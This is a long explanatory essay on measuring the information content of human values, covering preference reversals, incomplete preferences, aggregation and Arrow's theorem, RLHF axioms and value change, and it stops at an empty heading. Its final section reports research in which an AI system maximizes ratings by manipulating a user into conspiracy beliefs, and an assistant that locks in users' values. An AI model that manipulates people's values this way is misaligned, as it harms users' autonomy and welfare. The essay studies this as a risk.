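If 1,024 sets of assumptions are equally defensible, choosing one takes ten bits, and those ten bits describe the observer's conventions. This is a real possibility, because Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways in a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. A count should therefore list the bits used to choose the target separately from the bits used to describe it.

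### Preferences that people construct when asked

Both of Maria's observers assume that she already has a preference. Psychologists have found that people sometimes form a preference only when asked, and that their answer can depend on the form of the question.

The classic evidence concerns two kinds of bet. A "P bet" offers a high probability of winning a little, and a "$ bet" offers a small chance of winning a lot. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reported that people in laboratory experiments who chose the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet. To see whether this would happen outside the laboratory, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test at a casino in downtown Las Vegas, where 44 people played 53 complete games with their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972).

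In one pair, the P bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The $ bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. Players first chose between the two bets in each pair. Later they saw every bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A roulette wheel then generated an offer. Under the rules, players did best by naming what the bet was worth to them.

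Players chose the P bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they then put a higher price on the $ bet. The opposite reversal happened in 25 of 255 cases (10%). Careless errors should have been spread more evenly between the two kinds of reversal, and Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that no reasonable error rate explains the results. They propose that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. Eye-tracking has since supported this, as people look more at the amounts when they price bets and more at the probabilities when they choose.

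In the same counts, pooled over all players and favorable bets, the mutual information between which bet a player chose and which one they priced higher is only about 0.013 bits. Someone who recorded all the choices would have learned almost nothing about which bets the players priced higher. A description of these players' preferences must either cover both kinds of question or specify which kind counts.

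One reply is that people have stable values and the questions distort them. Lichtenstein and Slovic write that people's shortcuts may "do an injustice" to an "underlying system of values". On this view, the prices are biased and the choices may be closer to what people value. This is possible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because it included no independent measure of the players' values. Deciding which question to trust requires the same kind of assumption as deciding between Maria's evenings and her mornings.

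The experiment is also limited evidence about values in general. The bets in each pair had equal average payoffs, and most players used five-cent chips, so they had little reason to care which bet they got. They may all have had a stable preference for more money over less. The results are good evidence that people construct some preferences between closely matched options, but not that they construct strong preferences, such as the preference for not losing a hand.

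### Gaps in a person's preferences

Sometimes a person has no preference to report, however the question is worded. Suppose Maria could spend a year studying law, learning the cello, caring for her father or traveling. She would rather care for her father than travel, but she cannot rank any other pair. She may be unable to rank two options without finding them equally good. If law and the cello were exactly tied for her, a $100 grant for cello lessons would make her prefer the cello. If she still has no preference with the grant, then her values do not rank the two options, even as equals.

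A utility function gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. It therefore cannot represent a gap, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes utility functions for neglecting the possibility that some values have no common measure.

An exact record of what Maria does and does not prefer can be longer than a complete ranking that includes made-up answers for the pairs she hasn't ranked. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 strict rankings, so naming one takes log2 24, or about 4.6 bits. A partial order may leave some pairs unranked, as long as it is consistent (if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C). Four options have 219 partial orders, so naming one takes about 7.8 bits. But if any ranking that puts her father above traveling will do, one bit is enough, because half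 of the 24 rankings meet that condition.

The difference between partial orders and strict rankings grows quickly with the number of options. Suppose 1,000 options are split into an upper and a lower group of 500, with no ranking within either group, and each upper option is either above a given lower option or unranked against it. There are 500 × 500 such pairs, and every combination of choices gives a consistent partial order, so there are at least 2^250,000 partial orders. Specifying an arbitrary one takes at least 250,000 bits, about 30 times the 8,530 bits for a strict ranking. The larger figure assumes that the unranked pairs follow no pattern. Someone with no preferences at all leaves every pair unranked, which takes only a few words to describe completely.

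Developers who want a utility function have to fill the gaps in a person's preferences. The online post *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, part of Armstrong's project, converts partial preferences into utility functions. A commenter on the project doubted that any standard technique could do this for the preferences that matter most. The commenter valued positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. A rule could still assign that system a number, but the number would come from the rule, so the length of the finished utility function would depend partly on the person and partly on whoever wrote the rule.

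### Whether there is an object to describe

Some people deny that human values exist as a definite object. One AI safety writer argues that they are useful descriptions of behavior, like the number of mountains in a range. A mass of rock with several summits can be one mountain, two or three, depending on how finely one looks. A program with a built-in utility function has that function however people describe it, but a person's behavior comes from habits, moods, social pressure and conflicting desires, and different observers can summarize it differently.

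Part of the evidence is that situations strongly affect behavior. In a 1973 study by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. About 10% of those in a hurry helped him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. The psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett estimated that a person's traits or past behavior correlate with what they do in a new situation at no more than about 0.3, which accounts for at most about 9% of the variation.

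This shows that single actions are hard to predict from values, but a hurried student may have valued both helping and being on time. The mountain comparison also allows a definite answer. Geographers can require a minimum drop between summits, and the number of mountains is then a fact about the terrain. Values may similarly have a definite description at each level of detail, but nobody has agreed on which level to use. The same writer warns that a full account of what someone means by "I like poetry" has no natural stopping point and could end up reproducing the whole brain, and so be as long as a description of the brain.

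Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts that people have values, which he defines as systematic preferences, but doubts that anyone could list them. Someone buying a product might first consider its price, safety and looks, then its reliability, its size, the effort of getting it and whether the seller deserves support. He writes that the number of relevant values "tends to multiply without limit" as one reflects. Most of them are also implicit, so people rely on them without noticing.

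Even if a person has a fixed list of criteria, the number of bits needed to describe their values depends on how the criteria combine. Heylighen imagines a buyer with 24 criteria and asks how to weigh them, and whether they simply add up. If they do, 24 weights of 16 bits each take 384 bits. If each pair of criteria can also interact, there are 276 more weights and the total is 4,800 bits. If every combination can matter separately, there are nearly 17 million weights, which take about 270 million bits.

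Heylighen concludes that a complete utility function for real-world decisions is impossible to specify. But "without limit" cannot be literally true of Maria at six o'clock, because her brain is finite and so is any description of how it would respond. The count depends on where the new criteria come from. If reflection uncovers values she already had, their length is fixed but still unknown, whereas if reflection creates them, asking Maria to list her values adds to them.

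## From one person's values to humanity's

Suppose researchers could settle what Maria values and describe it in a definite number of bits. There would still be about 8 billion other people, and "human values" could refer to at least four different things:

- the full list, which records everyone's values person by person
- the shared part, which contains only what everyone values
- the distribution, which records how common each value is but not who holds it
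- the output of an aggregation rule, a procedure such as voting that turns many people's values into one ranking or utility function

Some made-up numbers show how much their lengths can differ. Suppose all 8 billion people share a core of 10^9 bits, and each person's values take 1,000 more bits to record that person's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions that divide people. One person's values then take about 10^9 bits, nearly all in the core.

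| Object | Bits | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | about 8 × 10^12 | The core once, plus 1,000 bits for each person |
| Shared part | 10^9 | The core |
| Distribution | 10^9 + 7,000 | The core, plus the percentage of people who answer yes to each question, at 7 bits each |
| Output of a rule | at most 10^9 + 1,000 | The core, plus the majority's answer to each question |

The full list is about 8,000 times as long as any of the others. But for a reader who already has it, picking out one person takes only 33 bits, because log2 of 8 billion is 32.9. Describing Maria's values therefore takes either 33 bits or a billion, depending on whether the reader has the list. Leaving out people's identities would shorten the list by only 3%, because there are (8 × 10^9)! ways to order 8 billion people, and log2 of that number is about 2.5 × 10^11.

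Nobody has measured how many bits of values people share or how many are particular to each person, and other assumptions give very different results. If 8 billion people shared a core of only 1,000 bits and each had 10^9 further bits, the full list of their values would take about 8 × 10^18 bits.

### What people share

If the shared part includes only values that everyone holds, it may contain very little. Suppose each person has the same small chance of lacking some value, independently of everyone else. For the value to have a 50% chance of being held by all 8 billion people, each person's chance of lacking it must be about 1 in 11.5 billion. Few values would meet that standard, especially since the 8 billion include newborn babies. A looser definition could count whatever 99% or 90% of adults value, but then the length of the shared part would depend on the threshold.

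People can also share a value and still want incompatible things. Suppose Ana and Ben each want the last place at a good school for their own child. One sentence describes both wishes, so it would go into the core, but Ana and Ben rank the two outcomes in opposite orders. A long shared core therefore doesn't guarantee that people agree about what should happen.

### When a whole is simpler than its parts

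Humanity's values don't necessarily take as many bits to describe as one person's, because a whole can be simpler than its parts. For example, a program that prints every string of n bits needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log2 n bits. For n = 1,000, that is about 10 bits plus the instructions, while most of the strings it prints take about 1,000 bits each.

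The physicist Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, makes the same point about probabilities. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is easy to describe, but a number drawn from it almost always has infinitely many patternless digits. Tegmark argues that the universe as a whole may likewise contain almost no information, even though the part any observer sees looks extremely complex.

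The distribution of values across people could be simpler than one person's values. If people's answers to the 1,000 questions were like independent tosses of a fair coin, a few dozen bits would describe the pattern, compared with 1,000 bits for one person's answers. Real answers would presumably be related to each other, so the distribution would take more bits to describe. Recording how often people say yes to both questions in each pair takes another 499,500 percentages, or about 3.5 million bits, which is far more than 1,000 but still small compared with the core.

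There is a limit to how much simpler a set can be than its members, because anyone who has the set can pick out a member by its position:

K(member) ≤ K(set) + log2(size of the set) + c.

The set of all 1,000-bit strings has 2^1,000 members, so it can be about 1,000 bits simpler than one of them. The list of living people's values has only 8 billion entries, so apart from the constant it can be at most 33 bits simpler than its most complex entry. A much shorter description would have to cover far more people than exist, such as everyone who could have existed. It would then include many sets of values that nobody holds, and a developer would need more bits to pick out the ones that people do hold.

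### How many components describe the differences

The figure of 1,000 bits per person is invented, but some research on reward models is relevant to how large the real figure might be. A reward model is a program that developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for a small set of components they could combine to represent many different preferences.

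They started with 550,000 pairs of chatbot responses in which a person, or in some cases a GPT model, had marked the better one. A language model turned each response into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the smaller model they used. They subtracted the rejected response's list from the preferred one's and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions in which these differences varied most. Each direction can be used to score responses, and a weighted combination of directions can represent a particular taste.

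The researchers tested this on five qualities, including humor and scientific rigor, using five examples of each to set the weights on 100 directions. With the smaller model, the weighted combination predicted the preferred response 90.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary reward model with a single score. Using more than 100 directions helped little, and most of the directions that did best on some quality were among the first 40.

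100 weights at 16 bits each take 1,600 bits, close to the invented figure. The directions take about 3.3 million bits, but everyone can share them, along with the language model that produces the numbers. This resembles the example's large shared core with a small addition for each person.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about how much real people differ. Luo and colleagues did not compare individuals. Their components describe how preferred responses differ from rejected ones across the whole dataset, and their "users" were qualities such as humor, which are simpler than any real person. Randomly chosen directions also did well, reaching 84.8% with the smaller model, so nearly three quarters of the improvement did not depend on finding the right components. (With a larger model, the best random set gave about a third of the improvement.)

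Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They took 18,319 choices between chatbot responses and had GPT-4o suggest why each person had chosen as they did. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, over 89% of which fit into 21 categories, such as clarity and thoroughness. When fifty human raters tried to explain a sample of the choices, they picked "other reason" only 8.35% of the time. But the raters were explaining strangers' choices, and the categories are broad. "Clarity" covers 474 of the original preferences, so someone who knows the category still needs up to 9 bits to identify the exact preference.

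Both studies used judgments about chatbot responses. People who all like clear answers may still disagree about abortion or the treatment of animals, and describing those disagreements could take more or fewer components.

### Arrow's theorem

For some purposes, an AI system could use the distribution of people's values directly. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a goal called distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match those of a population. If 60% of people would answer yes to a question, the model would answer yes 60% of the time. The paper also cites evidence that standard alignment training can make a model's answers less varied and less like people's. But some decisions, such as whether a city should build a dam, allow only one answer. Unless everyone would agree after enough reflection, these decisions require a rule for combining different preferences.

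Majority voting is an obvious way to combine people's values. Suppose a town can afford only one of a hospital, a school or a park. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the school, then the park, then the hospital, and Chloe prefers the park, then the hospital, then the school. Two of the three prefer the hospital to the school, two prefer the school to the park, and two prefer the park to the hospital. Recording all three rankings takes only 7.8 bits, but they yield no majority ranking because the majority preferences form a cycle.

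The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem is much wider than majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he asked which rules could turn people's rankings into a social ranking while meeting five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
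- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the result always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of x and y in the result depends only on how people rank x against y.

If there are at least three alternatives and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting breaks the second condition. Giving points for each place in people's rankings avoids cycles but breaks the fifth. Suppose three townspeople rank the hospital first, the school second and the park third, while two others rank the school first, the park second and the hospital third. With two points for first place and one for second, the school gets 7 points and the hospital 6. If those two now move the park to last place, the hospital gets 8 points and overtakes the school, although nobody has changed how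 they rank the hospital against the school.

Arrow allowed only rankings as input, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A rule that uses grades or measured utilities can avoid his result, but adding up utilities requires a common scale. Doubling every number in Ana's utility function leaves her preferences unchanged but doubles her influence on the total. Setting a separate scale for each of 8 billion people, at 16 bits each, would take about 1.3 × 10^11 bits. A convention such as giving everyone's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0 takes far fewer bits to state, but other conventions are just as short and can give different results.

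Either way, the rule is part of what one has to specify:

K(result) ≤ K(everyone's values) + K(rule) + c.

Even with three people and three options, there are 216 combinations of strict rankings, and a rule can assign any of six results to each, so specifying an arbitrary rule takes about 558 bits. The rules people actually propose are much shorter, but a single bit can still change the outcome. In the vote with five townspeople, before anyone moves the park, a majority prefers the hospital to each alternative, but the school gets the most points. Choosing between the two rules takes one bit, which describes the rule and contains no information about the five people.

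According to lecture slides published by ICMS, a mathematics research center in Edinburgh, Arrow did not believe society has preferences. He saw the social ranking as a contingency plan, which gives society a second choice if its first is impossible. If he was right, an aggregation rule creates "humanity's values" rather than discovering them.

### What the theorems mean for AI objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, accepts that Arrow's assumptions may not apply to AI systems, which might, for example, be able to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Eckersley thinks that theorems from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, are harder to avoid. They apply even to one person's judgments about which outcomes are good for a population.

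The simplest of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four conditions that many people find plausible. In outline, with made-up welfare levels:

1. Start with a million people at a welfare level of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a very large number of people whose lives are just worth living, at level 1, does not make things worse.
2. Giving that whole population an equal level of 2 is at least as good, because it removes the inequality and most people gain.
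3. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better.
4. But some very happy population, say the original million, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, including the one at level 3.

The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the original, which contradicts the fourth. No utility function can satisfy all four, because the value it assigns to the last population would have to be both higher than the original's and not higher.

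Eckersley argues that training on human feedback does not remove the conflict, because people's own pairwise judgments contain it. One could give up one of the conditions, and specifying which one takes only two bits. But Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build that choice into an AI system while people disagree so much about it. The alternative is an objective that leaves some comparisons open. It must leave at least two of the four open, because settling any three would also settle the fourth. Such an objective is a partial order, so, like Maria's preferences, it can take more bits to specify than a complete ranking.

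AI developers already use an aggregation rule in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they collect many people's comparisons of model responses and fit one reward function to all of them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this step as a form of voting. In its model, each response has a known list of features, each person ranks responses by a weighted sum of those features, and the final reward function must also be a weighted sum of them.

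The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, calculates the odds of a choice with the same e^d formula Maria's observers used. Fitting it penalizes the reward function for each comparison it gets wrong, more for larger errors. Ge and colleagues prove that this method, and a broad class of similar ones, can violate two basic conditions. It can rank one response above another even though everyone prefers the other. It can also fail to return the majority ranking when one exists and a weighted sum could produce it. This happens because one set of weights has to fit every comparison, so getting a unanimous comparison wrong may reduce the penalties on others.

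Without the restriction to weighted sums, the Bradley-Terry method ranks responses the same way as the points system in the town's vote, and it respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both conditions within the restriction. Their theorem shows that violations are possible, but not how common they are in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm and reports fewer violations than with Bradley-Terry on both artificial and real data. So two developers can get different rankings from the same people's comparisons, and each can call the result "human preferences".

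### Agreeing on a process

Some philosophers would let people settle the matter through a fair process. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main challenge is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, develops this view and proposes that an AI system should follow the principles that fair processes produce. It argues that aligning a system with its user's intentions, or training it to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several people are involved and fails to justify the system's behavior to everyone it affects.

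Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds the proposal more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it only replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. Someone has to decide who takes part, who sets the agenda and what happens if the participants cannot agree. Gabriel considers three ways of identifying fair principles. Choosing one of them takes only 1.6 bits, but each would need a full description before anyone could use it. If the process turns people's rankings into a social ranking, Arrow's theorem applies to it too.

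This does not make the proposal circular. People who disagree about policy often accept the same election rules, so a process may be easier to agree on than an outcome. A description of the process could also be much shorter than a list of everyone's values. But two fair processes might produce different principles, and both sets could be legitimate. That would be acceptable if the aim is to justify an AI system's behavior to the people it affects. It is a problem for anyone who wants to count the bits in humanity's values, because there would be more than one set to measure.

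### The cost of reaching agreement

A process that requires agreement also requires people to exchange information. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives a lower bound on how much. The model has N agents, who can be people or AI systems, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible situation a number between 0 and 1. The agents send each other messages until, with high probability, any two of them have expected values within ε of each other for every objective. Nayebi's result is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, this takes at least on the order of

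M N² log(1/ε) bits.

With 8 billion agents, one objective and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 4 × 10^20 bits if the unstated constant is 1. That is about 50 million times the length of the full list in the example. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should seek agreement on a small set of objectives.

The proof appears in an extended version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025). Each agent has a private number, and the objective is the sum of all the numbers, suitably scaled. For one agent to learn another's number to within ε takes about log2(1/ε) bits. Adding up these bits for every pair of agents and every objective produces the N² factor.

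However, a single message can carry information for many pairs. Everyone could send their number to one coordinator, who adds the numbers and sends back the total. At 40 bits per message, which is precise enough here, 16 billion messages take 6.4 × 10^11 bits, over 600 million times fewer than the formula gives. So N² overstates the communication needed even in the proof's own example.

Even if the bound were correct, it would cover only the worst case and grow only in proportion to M. For one person and one AI system with 1,000 objectives, it comes to about 27,000 bits, or three kilobytes. Nayebi does prove a larger bound for a narrower class of methods, in which part of the bound is multiplied by the number of possible situations, which can be enormous.

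The bound also measures the amount of communication, which can be very different from description length. In a yes-or-no referendum of 8 billion people, the ballots contain up to 8 billion bits, but the result takes only one bit. So even if people must exchange many bits to reach agreement, what they agree on may have a short description.

Finally, the agents in the model all have the same objectives and differ only in what they believe about the world. Similarly, two doctors who both want to know whether a drug works, but have seen different patients, should reach similar conclusions once they have shared enough of what they know. Ana and Ben have different objectives, so they could tell each other everything they know about the school and still each want the last place for their own child.

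## How change over time affects the count

Ana wants her child to get the last place at the school this year, but in fifteen years she probably won't care who gets it. Her values may not have changed, because a fixed rule such as "put my child's education first" leads to different wishes once the child has grown up. But if she comes to think that places should go to the poorest families, a description of her values that was accurate this year will be wrong. Anyone counting the bits in that description therefore has to say what point in time it covers.

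### A date, a history or a rule

If values change, "human values" could refer to:

- values at one date
- the history, meaning values at every date over some period
- the rule of change, which turns the values at one date, together with what happens next, into the values at a later date

These targets have different lengths. Suppose a reader already has a society's values at the start and wants its values t years later. The sender can supply the rule, the number of years and a record of every relevant event that the rule does not predict. The reader then applies the rule t times, adding the events as they come up. So, apart from a few bits to mark where each part ends,

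K(values at t given values at the start) ≤ K(rule) + log2 t + K(events) + c,

where c is the length of a program that carries out these steps.

If change is lawful, meaning that the rule alone determines what comes next, a description of the values doesn't need to record any events. Only the date gets longer as time passes, from about 7 bits for 100 years to about 14 bits for 10,000. Describing the whole history takes no more bits than describing the final values, because the reader has to work through every earlier stage to reach them.

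Contingent change, which depends on unpredictable events, takes more information to describe than predictable change. Suppose a society's values consist of its answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each year one answer, picked at random, flips. Identifying that answer takes about 10 bits, so a full history of the changes grows by about 10 bits a year. A description of how the answers at a single date differ from the original ones grows more slowly, because the order of the flips doesn't matter and a second flip of the same answer undoes the first. After 100 years, about 91 answers differ from the original ones, and identifying them takes about 440 bits, compared with about 1,000 for the history. After 10,000 years, the history takes about 100,000 bits, but the current answers still take at most 1,000, one bit for each question.

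That ceiling holds only if the questions stay the same. If a society keeps finding new things to disagree about, as people did after the invention of the internet, the number of bits needed to describe its values at any one date can also grow.

In physical systems, too, a short rule can produce a long record of chance. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, simulated cream mixing into coffee. The starting arrangement and the random rule for moving particles both have short descriptions, but describing the exact arrangement later takes many bits, nearly all of which record the outcomes of random moves. A blurred picture of the cup is easy to describe at the start and again once the liquids have mixed. When the particles interacted, the complexity of the blurred picture rose and then fell.

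A blurred description of a society's values could likewise leave out most of the accidents in its history. But Aaronson and his co-authors ask who decides which details are incidental. For coffee, they think physics suggests an answer, because large features are easier to observe than small ones. Values have no equally natural criterion. A country may have adopted one religion rather than another by accident, but its people probably wouldn't consider the choice incidental.

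The count also depends on how much history the reader knows. A language model trained on books that record past events needs little extra information to get from the values of 1900 to those of today. Nobody has a record of future events, so a description of the values of 2100 written now would have to include the relevant ones.

As for the rule, nobody has written one that predicts real societies, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a simple one. They represent each person's values as a point, V, in a space with several dimensions. Each person has an AI assistant, and at every step the point moves:

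V(t+1) = V(t) + random step + a(N − V(t)) + b(E(t) − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t)).

N is the average of the values of the person's neighbors, E is the set of values best suited to current conditions, and M is the assistant's model of what the person values. The weights a, b and α set how strongly each one influences the person's values.

The formula fits on one line, so the length of the history depends mostly on how E moves. For the mathematical analysis, Tomašev and his co-authors let E move at constant speed in one direction, which is lawful change. In the simulations, it can take a small step in a new random direction each time, and it can also make sudden jumps. Suppose there are ten dimensions and each move takes 160 bits to record, 16 for each dimension. Over 1,000 years, one jump a century adds about 1,600 bits, plus 80 or so for the dates, whereas a random step every year adds 160,000.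 Slow drift can look more orderly than a series of revolutions and still take far more bits to describe. (Small steps may need less precision, which would narrow the gap.)

### Answers that change within days

How much people's values really change, and how closely those changes follow a pattern, are empirical questions. The best evidence over short periods comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ.

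The study had up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the patients so that people would not recognize the repeats. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

Depending on the comparison, an average of 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from their most frequent answer. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored one patient. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often two models of the same person agreed about 10,000 new pairs of patients, beyond what chance would produce. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

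To convert the 6% and 20% into information, suppose that all the changes are noise. Each person has a fixed disposition on each comparison, and each answer independently misreports it with probability p. If the two dispositions are equally likely beforehand, an answer carries

1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits.

Each comparison then gives at most about 0.67 bits at a 6% error rate and 0.28 bits at 20%. Recovering a patternless ranking of 1,000 outcomes would take at least 12,700 or 30,700 comparisons, respectively, instead of 8,530. This kind of noise makes the target harder to learn, but describing the ranking would still take 8,530 bits.

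If the changes are real, they add information to the target instead of removing it from the data. Recording which 20% of 1,000 answers have changed since the last session takes about 720 bits, or 0.72 bits per answer, the same amount that noise at that rate would remove from each answer. The cause of the changes therefore determines whether an observer should subtract these bits from the data or add them to the history.

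The results give some reasons to doubt the pure noise account. If dispositions were fixed, two models of the same person should agree as well after eight days as after two. The error rate also varied with the difficulty of the comparison, so a single figure for p is too simple. Measuring each answer against the person's own majority also understates how unsettled people were. Someone who answered by coin toss all six times across the three sessions would differ from their own majority only about 34% of the time, not 50%. Some people included in the 20% average may therefore have had no disposition on that comparison and constructed a preference each time.

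To look for causes, Keswani and colleagues divided people by how steady their answers were and by how well their models agreed from session to session. The 147 people who were steady on both measures relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, as did the 49 whose answers were steady but whose models changed. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or grown tired. Either way, their values took fewer bits to describe. For example, eight weights of 16 bits each take 128 bits, but three weights, plus a note of which three facts they apply to, take 54.

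Another 55 people gave unsteady answers but kept weighing many facts in much the same way, which looks like noise in close decisions. The remaining 153 gave unsteady answers and also changed how much weight they gave to different facts. They could have been reconsidering or answering carelessly. The error rate of a model trained on a person's own answers was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one, and in three of four tests its errors increased over time. The researchers concluded that choices alone can't show why someone's preferences changed, and that future studies should also collect people's reasons.

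### Forty years of surveys

Most changes in values probably take longer than two weeks. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) uses data from the World Values Survey, which has asked the same questions since 1981. The data cover 40 questions about values and 406,185 people in 76 countries.

Countries' values moved apart on 27 of the 40 survey questions, although some social scientists had expected them to become more like those of Western democracies as countries modernized and traded more. If that had happened, the later values of many countries would take few bits to describe, because they would all be nearly the same. The standard deviation of national averages grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. In Australia's first survey, 39% of people named obedience as an important quality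 in children, compared with 32% in Pakistan's first survey. By the latest surveys, the figure had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

These are large social changes, but they add few bits. A spread that grows by 141% is 2.41 times as wide. If the distribution keeps its shape, recording each country's average to the same precision takes log2 2.41, or about 1.27, more bits, which is under 100 bits for all 76 countries. Even if the answers to all 40 questions had diverged as much, the total increase would be less than 4,000 bits. These figures cover only national averages, but Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in how much people within a country disagreed.

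The surveys also suggest that a rule for how values change can't depend on wealth alone. Income per person in Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. A rule that fits both places needs another input, perhaps region or a record of events such as Hong Kong's return to China in 1997.

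A term for region might explain much of the change, since values in neighboring countries have become more alike even as values worldwide have diverged. But the divergence has slowed in the later surveys, and Jackson and Medvedev warn that the pattern may be specific to the decades after decolonization and the Cold War. Forty years of data are not enough to show whether it is a general law or the result of particular historical events.

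### Systems that change the values they serve

AI systems may change people's values. Tomašev and his co-authors cite an experiment in which brief conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. Beliefs are not values, but a system that can change people's beliefs may also be able to change their values.

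In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a "dynamic reward Markov decision process" to describe the problem. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states and one reward function. The dynamic version adds "cognitive states", which include anything that affects a person's judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

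In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates a round with conspiracy theories at −100 and a round without them at 10. But one round of them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates a round with them at 100 and a round without them at −100. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob would give each round at the time. Over three rounds, doing nothing gives a total of 30, while showing him conspiracy theories every time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The best policy by this measure is to convert him, although he would have objected at the start. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar objective.

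A system that uses Bob's initial ratings will leave him alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it starts, it will keep him one and pull him back if he recovers. A system that uses his final ratings will turn him into a conspiracy theorist even if there is only one round. A more cautious objective requires that every version of Bob be at least as well off, by his own ratings, as he would be without the system. In this case, the system can meet that requirement only by doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence in some cases or can make the system too cautious to be useful.

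Naming one of the eight objectives takes 3 bits, and after that the target is fixed again. Carroll and colleagues prove that any choice of objective turns the problem into an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, although that function may have to score whole histories instead of single moments. So changing values can still have a definite description length, though it may be large. Ten rounds with Bob allow 1,024 sequences of actions, and giving each sequence one of 1,024 scores takes 10,240 bits if the scores follow no pattern. The eight objectives take far fewer bits because each is a brief formula that a reader can apply to Bob's ratings.

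Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system's actions change the values by which people later judge it. For example, people who get used to AI systems may become more willing to let them act on their own. The system's actions are then among the events in the inequality above. A developer who wants a system to follow Bob's future values cannot work out those values without knowing what the system will do, which depends on what the developer builds.

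This circle can have more than one solution. If the system always shows Bob conspiracy theories, he will come to want them, and if it never does, he won't. Each system matches the values Bob ends up with under it. Choosing between them takes one bit, which comes from the developer and not from Bob.

A system might also shorten the description of people's values by making the people more predictable. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant updates its picture of the user gradually:

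M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t).

If the user's values drift steadily, M trails them by 1/λ steps, or ten steps when λ is 0.1. Since the assistant also pulls the user toward M, it keeps the user close to their past values. People in the model use an assistant more when it matches their current values, so a person and an assistant can keep matching each other while both fall behind a changing world. Tomašev et al. call this a trust trap. They warn that strong alignment to a fixed or slowly updated picture of people can lock values in, and they favor systems that adapt. Locked-in values would add almost nothing to the history, so a low count doesn't show that a system has served people well.

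### Which changes should count

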